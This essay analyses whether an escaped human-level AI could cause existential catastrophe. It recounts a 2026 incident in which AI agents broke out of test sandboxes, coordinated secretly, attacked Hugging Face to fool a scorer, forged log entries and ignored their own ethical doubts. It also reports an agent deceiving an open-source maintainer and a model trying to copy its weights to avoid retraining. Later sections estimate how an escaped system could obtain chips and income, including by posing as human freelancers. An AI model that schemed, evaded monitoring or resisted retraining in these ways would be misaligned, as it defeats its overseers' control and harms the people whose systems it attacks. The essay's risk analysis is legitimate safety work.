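# Whether an Escaped Human-Level AI Could Cause an Existential Catastrophe

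## What human-level, escaped and existential mean here

In the strict sense used by AI safety researchers, an AI system escapes when a copy of it runs on computers that its developer does not control. Much of the older writing on the subject assumes a machine far more intelligent than any person, which makes the danger fairly easy to argue for. If the system is only about as capable as a skilled human professional, some researchers expect familiar kinds of trouble, on the scale of organised crime or a bad computer worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself). Others think that even such a system could cause human extinction or leave people permanently without control over their own future. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because writers use "human-level", "escaped" and "existential" to mean different things.

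### Weights, copies and compute

The systems discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. To train one, a developer starts with random weights, runs the network on huge quantities of text and on practice tasks, and adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt to improve the next one. Training a leading model occupies a large data centre for months. The trained model is stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run it. Each running instance is one copy. The number of copies that can run at once, and their speed, depend on compute, which means computing power, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations.

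A skilled person has no such file. A surgeon's knowledge is stored in the connections of one brain, and nobody can copy it into another, so the next surgeon needs another decade or so of training. A copy of a model has all the original's skills immediately and needs only storage and chips. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio adds that copies can pool their experience over fast connections, so that each learns from what all the others have encountered. Developers already do something similar when they train one network across many machines. Bengio also compares the energy available to each, about 12 watts for a human brain and something like a million watts for a cluster of 10,000 AI chips.

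Building the lessons of a thousand copies into the model itself takes compute, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs and changing them requires more training. Copies can easily share written notes, as people do, but this is a weaker way to pool experience. Compute also limits how many copies can work at once. Duplicating the file is easy, but each copy needs chips to run on.

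### A human-level system is more than one human

Human-level AI here means a system where each running copy does most remote intellectual work about as well as one skilled professional. Remote work is work a person could do from a desk with a computer and a telephone. The system can write software, run accounts, draft contracts and talk to suppliers, but it needs a person or a robot to carry a box or work at a laboratory bench.

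"Human-level" still fits real systems badly because their abilities are so uneven. They can read the whole internet fairly quickly, as Bengio notes, which no person could do, but they lack some of the tricks for learning that evolution built into human brains. No human professional has that mix of abilities. An 80,000 Hours interview, *Landmark new METR report*, describes them in a heading as "Brilliant idiots in data centres". The interview is about the work of METR, a group that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

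An average over such a profile is a poor guide to danger. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, points out that the case for worry depends on how good a system is at the particular tasks that help it gain power, and needs no single quantity called general intelligence. A system better than any person at finding software flaws could do more harm than its average suggests. But a long plan tends to fail at its weakest stage, and a system with poor judgement about which plan to follow may waste its abilities on bad ones.

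The term "human-level" is also misleading because there could be many such AIs. Bales and colleagues distinguish "supercapability", where each system far outdoes people at useful tasks, from "supernumerosity", where capable AIs are very numerous. Following the writer Holden Karnofsky, they argue that software is easy to copy, so the population of capable AIs could grow very large, and if the copies cooperated, their numbers alone might win them substantial power. Bengio goes further and expects that a computer with merely human-level learning ability would generally surpass human intelligence, given its memory, reading speed and ability to replicate. Assuming a human-level system rules out supercapability at the outset, at least across all useful tasks. The case for catastrophe then has to rest on numbers, on later improvement, or on people voluntarily handing over power, for instance by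 letting AI run military drones.

A thousand copies of a human-level AI working day and night are closer to a company than to an employee. But unlike a company's staff, they all have the same strengths and blind spots, so adding a copy adds labour but no new skills.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

An AI agent is a model that can run commands and use tools as well as write replies. Developers usually let agents work inside a sandbox, a virtual computer with its own files and restricted internet access. *AI escaped its sandbox*, a LessWrong post for non-programmers, explains that in practice an agent escapes by running a series of commands that give it more access than the sandbox's designers intended. According to the post, much of the public confusion arises because people hear "escape" and picture an AI copying itself onto outside servers and running there independently.

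*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. Breaking in means accessing someone else's computers without permission. Human criminals do this every day by exploiting technical flaws or tricking staff, and with ingenuity they can occasionally reach even machines that have no network connection. Breaking out means that an AI acts outside its permitted environment while its weights stay on the developer's machines. In a full escape, a copy of the weights runs on computers that the developer does not control. In insider infiltration, the threat comes from AI already working inside an organisation. Sourbut writes that AI systems have broken in and broken out, while full escape and infiltration are still hypothetical, though perhaps close.

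In July 2026, an OpenAI model left its sandbox (a breakout) and then broke into the AI company Hugging Face (a break-in) to get the answers to a test. Scientific American quoted one opinion that the agent had cheated at its task and had not "gone rogue". The terms used here describe where a program ran, not its motives.

Full escape is much harder than breakout because of how the work is split across machines. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server*, a LessWrong post about the same incident, describes three jobs that almost certainly run on different computers. One computer holds the weights and produces the model's output, another tracks the agent's progress and passes along its requests, and a third runs the agent's commands. A sandbox breakout happens on the third, so the agent would still have to reach the machine with the weights and move a very large file off it, past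 controls that limit how much data can leave. *But have the weights left the server* is more concerned with who has checked for a full escape than with how likely one is, and it calls on developers to show after every breakout that no copy of the weights got away. That is a fair request, since the belief that no full escape has happened rests largely on what companies have looked for in their own records.

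Another commenter raises a case that falls between the types. Besides its weights, an agent needs a harness, the ordinary software that feeds the model its instructions and carries out its commands. Suppose the harness moves to an outside computer and uses stolen passwords to keep calling the model on the developer's servers. The weights have not moved, but this is still a rogue deployment, which means AI agents running without human knowledge or permission, whether inside or outside the company that made them. A full escape that nobody sanctioned is also a rogue deployment, but it is harder to stop, because a developer can cancel stolen passwords once it discovers them but cannot revoke weights copied to somebody else's computer.

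METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined rogue deployments inside AI companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. 80,000 Hours reports that, as part of this work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic with instructions to imagine himself as an evil version of its model Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment unnoticed. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them robust enough to survive serious security and monitoring efforts. It expects robustness to increase as models improve. METR was judging what the agents could do, so its conclusion is consistent with Sourbut's remark,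 seven months later, that infiltration has yet to happen.

From here on, "the escaped system" means all the copies that run after a full escape, taken together.

### How bad is existential?

Disasters can be ranked on a rough scale of four levels. The lowest is local damage, such as criminals locking a hospital's records for a week. Next is a national disaster, such as the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which left some 18,000 people in Japan dead or missing. A global catastrophe, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons, harms a large share of humanity, but civilisation could still recover. An existential catastrophe is one with no recovery. For example, AI systems might gain control of all the world's weapons and industry, leaving billions of people alive but unable to take any of it back. Nothing at this level has occurred in human history, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked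 in an interview with Global Policy.

The standard definition comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom also classified risks by scope and intensity. In a later version of that grid, discussed in Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), an existential risk is terminal in intensity and transgenerational in scope, which means that it affects everyone now alive and everyone who could ever live. However horrific a catastrophe is, it is not existential if humanity could recover from it. Bostrom therefore counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as an endurable risk. The same regime would be an existential risk if it had no prospect of ever ending.

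The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia. Extinction alone would be a poor definition. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will certainly die out at some point, if only when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

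Ord's wording suits AI better than Bostrom's. An AI that replaced humanity would arguably be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so under a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, such life need not have been annihilated. Here existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and a lasting loss of control counts even if nobody dies. Takeover means that AI systems gain power over humanity that people cannot take back. Other writers use different definitions. Bales and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential, many of which are existential in the sense used here. Bengio uses "potentially rogue AI" for an AI that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humans, which might or might not be existential.

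### Two expectations, and the steps between escape and ruin

People who expect an escaped AI to do only limited harm start from the record of computer crime. Break-ins, viruses and fraud cost the world trillions of dollars a year, yet Sourbut, who is concerned about AI, still calls the problem largely manageable because defenders find and repair the flaws, ideally before attackers find them. An escaped system would be one more attacker, though a capable one. A commenter under the LessWrong post on weights compares rogue AIs to the first computer viruses of the 1980s. On this view, they would do damage but would not take over, because they are not superintelligent and cannot improve faster than the AIs in the laboratories. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the defenders' AI stays ahead and that the defenders use it.

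People who expect worse take "human-level" to describe the escaped system when it starts, and think the danger depends on how powerful it could become. They deny that it would stay one criminal among many. It could copy itself as fast as it got chips, spend what it earned on more of them, and perhaps improve. It could also recruit human helpers or sell its services to a hostile state. People would be giving AI more to do every year, so it might gain some power without a fight. The commenter who doubts a direct takeover concedes an indirect route, in which rogue AIs make it impossible to pause AI development and a more capable system arrives as a result.

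Between a full escape and irreversible harm lie roughly these steps:

1. The escaped system gets computers. It needs chips that can run a very large model, and either money to rent them or the skill to steal time on them.
2. It stays running while developers, cloud companies and governments look for it and try to switch it off.
3. It improves, or at least keeps within reach of the newer models that laboratories can turn against it.
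4. It does damage on a large scale, most obviously through attacks on computer networks.
5. It kills nearly everyone, including people in places that a war or an epidemic would ordinarily miss.
6. It takes control from people, and keeps it.

These steps need not all happen, or happen in this order. Either killing nearly everyone or taking control would be existential without the other. Large-scale damage could come before any improvement, and a big enough population of copies might not need improvement. Each shortcut makes disaster more likely than a reader would guess from multiplying six small chances together.

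Why an AI would attempt any of this is a separate dispute. Bales and colleagues split the worry into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might obtain it, why that might end in catastrophe, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. The usual answer to the first is the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, which holds that money, resources and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all pursue them. Critics reply that whether future systems seek power depends on the goals they actually have, which training and human intentions will shape.

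We assume below that the escaped system has harmful aims, and consider what it could do. This assumption does not settle whether the system would improve itself. Bales and colleagues report Salib's argument that even a hostile system might hesitate to do so, because it could not be sure of controlling the goals of its improved successor.

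## What escaped AI agents did in 2026 and what limited the damage

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is the best-documented case so far of AI agents acting outside their developer's control. About 700 agents attacked it, though at first it looked like only one or two. OpenAI, whose computers were running all of them, found out a week after the attack ended.

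### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each problem, an agent must attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. OpenAI was using the test to measure two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, and had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. Some of the problems may be impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models.

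On 7 July OpenAI began a new round of runs with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. From 8 July some of them got past their restrictions, reached the public internet and set up a shared message board. The main attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and gained full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords for internal services, including the staff messaging system.

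Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Some 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

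The length of the attack is less certain. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions, which took place over two and a half days according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a security think tank, gives four and a half days. The shorter figure matches OpenAI's dates for the break-in itself. The longer one would fit if it includes the preparations from 9 July onwards.

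Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings within hours of finding each other, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would go through their records and fail anyone who had cheated. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, by an AI-assisted count that the investigators had no time to check closely. OpenAI's initial statement, on 21 July, had instead described models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

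OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their strings on the first day and received full marks.

### Who noticed, and what stopped it

OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. The first note from one agent to others dates from 12 May, during training. By 26 May agents had unapproved internet access, and around that time an internal team saw both the access and the message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed a shared internal service, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the next day. According to OpenAI, the people leading the July response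 did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert went off about activity inside OpenAI's own network. Among files that agents had stored in an outside account, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords that Hugging Face had already cancelled. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, The Decoder reports.

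OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including those that had been coordinating the rest. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them, because none had been discussing an approaching deadline. The agents were already losing interest, having found little about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. One of them attributed the error messages to an overloaded service and decided to wait.

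Hugging Face recovered fairly quickly. The Record reported that the company found no tampering with public models, datasets or the software it distributes, though the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets. The company closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its passwords, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

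OpenAI took longer. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned back to the company's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of linked machines that supported the sandboxes. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model, but four days later it was still finding and shutting down another version from the same family. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

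### Whether the weights left

The agents' commands reached other companies' computers, but the models themselves kept running at OpenAI throughout the breakout. According to *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, the agents did not take their weights with them, and as a last resort somebody could have physically unplugged the right machines.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists quarantining the research model's weights among OpenAI's responses, but does not state whether a copy had left the company. Nobody has reported finding one elsewhere.

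There are good reasons to think none exists. The weights are usually kept separate from the machines where agents run commands, and developers have a strong commercial reason to guard them, since a rival could use a stolen copy. The weights are also very large. One of the larger files the agents took from Hugging Face was 731 megabytes, and a leading model's weights are probably hundreds of times bigger, so moving them out of a monitored network would be hard to miss.

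Critics doubt that anyone was watching. OpenAI overlooked its agents' attack for a week, so its report that it noticed nothing else offers little reassurance. The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues does not fill the gap, because its terms excluded the extent of the security compromise and the period it covered ended on 13 July. The agents took over OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July, and if they ever came near the weights, it was most likely that week. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but a firm working for OpenAI is not an independent check.

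The records are slightly suspect because agents, trying to fool the scorer they imagined, developed ways to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they received. All were small, obvious tests, but the outside investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with false entries in the transcripts it handed over. The investigators also had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied for most of the reading on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

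OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published findings, although the investigators state that they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, which seems like the right comparison. A leak of the weights in July is unlikely, but that conclusion relies on how such systems are normally built and on OpenAI's own searches, and no outsider has publicly tested it.

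### Other incidents, and a scale for them

The Hugging Face attack prompted other developers to search their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, going back to April, in which its Claude models had got into the live systems of three organisations. The agents didn't need to break out, because a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without it. In one run, IST reports, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that then ran on fifteen strangers' computers. The model had written that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that the whole setting was staged. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

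The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 17 unapproved actions in its own hacking tests, which allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer recognized the deception and refused.

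Anthropic attributed its own incidents to a misunderstanding with the outside partner that provided the test environment. The instructions had set no limits on what Claude could access, so it treated the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise. The British institute found no evidence that its cases had caused harm, but called them the first clear real-world sign of risks from autonomy and deception that nobody had specifically prompted.

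IST's Loss of Control Risk Schema rates such events from Level 0, where AI systems operate normally, to Level 5, where the means of controlling them have fundamentally failed. The schema distinguishes indicators, which are worrying kinds of behaviour such as deception or taking resources without permission, from indications, which are documented cases of that behaviour. An event reaches Level 2 when it spreads from a test environment into live systems and when several indications point to the same indicator. IST puts the OpenAI incident, Anthropic's cases and the British ones at Level 2 because in all of them agents gained access or took resources without permission. It considers the attempt to deceive the volunteer the most worrying.

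The scale measures behaviour and where it happened but gives little weight to harm, so a break-in by 700 agents and a failed attempt to fool one volunteer can share a level. For the same reason, Level 2 does not mean two-fifths of the way to catastrophe.

### What each side infers

People who play the incident down point first to the small amount of damage and the agents' very narrow aims. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press (*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, ABC News, 2026) that people have attacked computers for as long as the internet has existed, and that models that can attack can also help to defend. Hugging Face used AI both to detect the intruders and to reconstruct what they had done. It had to use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because the safety filters on the leading commercial models blocked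 the analysis. Thickstun also noted that when a company is seeking investment, it benefits from stories about how dangerous its models are.

The test conditions were unusual as well. IST found that in every case it studied, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a path to the internet. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Some agents held back even without that setup. One asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset, and another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation.

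Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts many of these points, including that models have been scheming to cheat on tests for years, but still argues that a misaligned AI went rogue and that playing this down misses the point. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called the incident a warning shot, and OpenAI later used the same words.

Their argument relies more on how the agents behaved together than on the damage they did. Nobody had told these agents to cooperate, yet they divided up the work, appointed coordinators and passed notes to successors when their own time ran low. Some deliberately ruined their own chances on the test to gain information for the others. As the attack grew, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical,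 but carried on. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

OpenAI's hundredfold reduction in the behaviour helps less when agents can share what they find than it would if each agent worked alone. One agent started the main message board, and one agent's discovery on 11 July drew in hundreds of others within hours.

AI agents' abilities are also improving quickly. According to IST, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had stopped trying when they hit the same barrier, and the company expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Axios reported that in August OpenAI was holding back its next model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices. OpenAI said models of that class might have hacking abilities it classifies as critical, and it began requiring monitoring of their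 written reasoning whenever they use tools.

Both sides describe the same events accurately. The small amount of damage is good evidence about what these agents were trying to do, but not about what they could have done, since they never tried to cause harm for its own sake and most stopped because they were switched off.

### From a breakout to a full escape

A breakout shows whether agents can get into well-run systems, work together and go unnoticed, all of which an escaped system would need to do. It also shows how hard a behaviour can be to remove. The research model had trained while the first message board existed, and its agents rebuilt the board within about a day of the tests resuming. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across keys the earlier attackers had left and used them to regain administrator control. The activity outlasted the copies that began it, even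 though no weights were moved.

The incident is much weaker evidence about whether a model could steal its own weights, because there is no sign that these agents tried. They had little reason to. Several agreed to end their own runs to improve the group's test scores, so survival does not seem to have been their priority. A model with other motives might act differently. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes a controlled test from 2025 in which Claude Opus 4, led to believe that a hostile group was about to retrain it, tried to copy its weights to safety. Cotra has also argued that AI could gain power through the company that runs it, so a takeover might not require a full escape.

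The July agents also never had to support themselves. OpenAI supplied the chips and paid to run the agents, some of which had budgets large enough to run for days. When their runs ended on 12 July, the attack immediately lost the agents leading it. Nobody could stop an escaped system by cancelling a test, but it would have to find and pay for its own chips, and no agent in any of these incidents is known to have done that. The nearest attempt was by Claude Mythos 5, which tried and failed to get money for a phone number. It needed the number to register the account from which it published its package.

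## How many copies an escaped system could run

An escaped system would have to find its own chips, and the danger it posed would depend heavily on how many copies it could run on them. Estimates of AI populations range from about a hundred thousand to nearly two billion, because people differ in how much compute they assume each copy needs and in which populations they count.

### Karnofsky's calculation

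The best-known estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by numbers alone, without being superintelligent. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained the first human-level AI already has the hardware for an enormous number of copies. One division gives the count:

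copies for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Over a year, or about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, one copy would use 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the compute used for training could run a little over 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

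Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute a transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky used its framework, in which training takes much more compute than running, and chose values that fit a fairly early arrival, around 2036. His running figure of 10¹⁴ is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. His training figure of 10³⁰ is about ten times the report's projection of the compute available in 2036, and near the 30th percentile of what training might need if a model can learn from tasks that give quick feedback. Keeping his training figure but using the report's central estimate for running reduces the population to about 30 million. Karnofsky thought that using central values throughout would make the population larger, presumably because a later and bigger training run would leave more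 hardware available to run copies.

The several hundred million copies were only a starting point. Copies that can do skilled work can earn money to buy more hardware, and can look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thought this could quickly increase the number of copies to billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

### The same sum with current figures

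The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. That is about 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰ FLOP.

The computing power needed to run a copy is harder to estimate because it depends on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model writes to complete a task. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. On a set of software tasks from METR, the model used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. A copy that keeps up with one person would then need between 3 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, with a middle value near 2 × 10¹³. Karnofsky's guess of 10¹⁴ is towards the top of that range.

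Using Grok 4's training compute and GPT-5's running cost, the formula gives about 700,000 copies running for a year, with a range of 100,000 to 6 million depending on the inputs. The middle figure is about 400 times smaller than Karnofsky's, entirely because the training run was much smaller. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would happen around 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) doubts that the leading developers can keep expanding their compute this quickly unless AI starts to speed up the whole economy.

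Even 700,000 is probably too high for this hardware, because the formula assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic when they run a model as when they train it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* treats the time for each step of running a model as either the time needed for the arithmetic or the time needed to move data in from memory, whichever is longer. When memory is slower, the arithmetic units sit idle. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI assumes that chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed.

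Far fewer copies can run if each one reasons at length. Epoch estimates that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. In late 2025 OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard unit of computing power. If GPT-5 needed no more tokens than a person does, those chips could have done the work of 80 million people. With the token counts from METR's tasks, the figure falls to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch's overall estimate is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by an estimate for the human brain, gives only about 100,000. The width of Epoch's interval is a reason not to rely on any single number here, including the ones below.

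Running costs are also falling, which increases the number of copies an escaped system could run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen even faster, by about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An escaped system would get only some of these savings. It could use better software for running models as other people published it, but its own weights would stay the same size. Prices fall partly because developers replace large models with smaller ones that perform equally well. The system would have to train a smaller successor or use somebody else's model to benefit from that.

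The most recent estimate, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), covers all the AI chips that manufacturers are expected to produce from 2025 through 2027. It calculates how many chips can be made with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models (33 to 171 million in the full report). The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. Because agents can work through nights and weekends, even 33 to 171 million of them would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

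So a workforce of several hundred million is plausible by the end of 2027, at least if measured by hours of work. But it would take most of the world's AI chips, whereas Karnofsky expected one company's training hardware to be enough. The agents in these estimates also can't yet do everything a remote professional does. A model that can do so might well need more compute per copy.

### Copies that people deploy and copies that escape

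Very few of the copies in Karnofsky's main scenario have escaped. Companies create them because they are profitable, first by the hundred million in the developer's own data centres and then throughout the economy, and people supply the chips and electricity. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, and they lack only a way to coordinate and some property where nobody can switch them off.

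Karnofsky's second scenario better fits an escaped system, which starts with a file and no chips. In this scenario, people move cautiously and let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the world's computing power. A single AI could then break into enough servers to run a few copies, recruit some human allies, make money and rent more machines. From outside, it might look like a few people renting servers to trade on financial markets. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase for such a world, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". He considers this scenario in many ways the more dangerous one, because the AI would have little competition for server space.

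The world of 2026 is not much like Karnofsky's second scenario. Companies are using AI chips about as fast as they can install them, and Epoch reports that the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. An escaped system would have to outbid companies that run similar models legally, or steal from them. But if people stopped using their most capable models after a frightening incident, a lot of hardware would suddenly be idle, and the world would be much closer to that scenario.

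An escaped AI would not immediately have hundreds of millions of copies, though it is easy to confuse its escape with a scenario in which companies deploy AIs at that scale. It might win over some of the deployed AIs, but it would have to persuade or subvert them, and they wouldn't necessarily be copies of the same model.

### What a share of the world's chips would run

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Installation takes months, so Epoch estimates that about 16 million were running, or 12 million if installation takes longer than it assumes. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's total, and the rest was spread over cloud customers, smaller developers and uses such as choosing which advertisements to show. *New global AI computing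 capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

We can estimate the rent for a chip from OpenAI's accounts. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its hardware grew from the equivalent of 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. If it averaged about a million over the year, it paid about $16,000 per H100 equivalent, or $1.80 an hour. The table gives the hardware and rent for three shares of the chips running at the end of 2025. It also gives the number of copies that the same shares of the 2025–2027 chips could run.

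| Share of world AI compute | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Rent per year | Copies of a leading model, 2025–2027 chips | Copies of an efficient open model, same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,600 | $26 million | 3,300 to 17,000 | 190,000 |
| 1% | 160,000 | $2.6 billion | 330,000 to 1.7 million | 19 million |
| 5% | 800,000 | $13 billion | 1.7 to 8.6 million | 95 million |

The rent for a given share will be higher by 2027, since spending on AI hardware has been growing by about 70% a year.

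With 0.01% of the chips, an escaped system could work as many hours as 14,000 to 70,000 full-time workers. That is the size of a large company or intelligence agency, and a criminal organisation that large, with professional skills throughout, would be a serious problem for any government. With 1%, the system could match the hours of 1.4 to 7 million workers, and with 5%, 7 to 36 million. *Counting AGIs*, an attempt to estimate the first population of human-level AIs, puts the full-time workforce of the United States in 2024 at 135 million. Even if the system had 5% of the chips, humans would far outnumber its copies, and so would the AIs that other people would be running on the remaining 95%.

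The last column is included because an escaped system need not use its own weights for everything. It could download an efficient open model for routine work and keep its own copies for decisions that need better judgement. The total number of instances would then be between the last two columns, but most of them would be less capable than the system directing them.

### Earning the rent

In a 2024 online debate about rogue AI, one participant roughly estimated the hardware needed to run a very large model outside a specialised data centre. A model with 10 terabytes of weights would need about 20 servers with eight H100 chips each. Linked by an ordinary data-centre connection, those servers might produce 15,000 tokens per second. If the model used tokens at GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks, it would do 54 to 540 hours of human work every hour. Renting the 160 chips would cost about $2.6 million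 a year.

If the escaped system sold everything it produced at $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch uses for GPT-5, it would earn about $4.7 million a year. Spending all of that on rent would give it 1.8 times as much hardware the next year. But the world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the system's share would shrink. Falling prices are a bigger problem. If the market price of its work fell at the recent average of 47% a quarter, after three months it would be earning only $2.5 million a year, slightly less than the rent. A system better than GPT-5 could charge more at first, but its prices would fall at the same rate as competitors caught up.

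The system could earn far more if it could pass for human. Epoch estimates that software engineers earn $50 to $100 an hour. Even at the slow end of its range, the set-up above could sell about 470,000 hours a year, which at $50 an hour would bring in $24 million, enough to rent nine times the hardware. The system would need to pose as more than 200 full-time freelancers, each with a bank account and clients who never insist on meeting, which seems achievable for a capable system. To reach 1% of world compute in the same way, it would need to pose as more than 200,000 freelancers, and by then customers would probably question paying $50 for an hour of work that an AI company sells for $1 to $10.

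Trading on financial markets, which Karnofsky mentions, has a similar limit. Profits depend on noticing what other traders have missed, and many of those traders would be using AI as good as the escaped system. Fraud and extortion avoid price competition, but they give the police a reason to look for the culprit.

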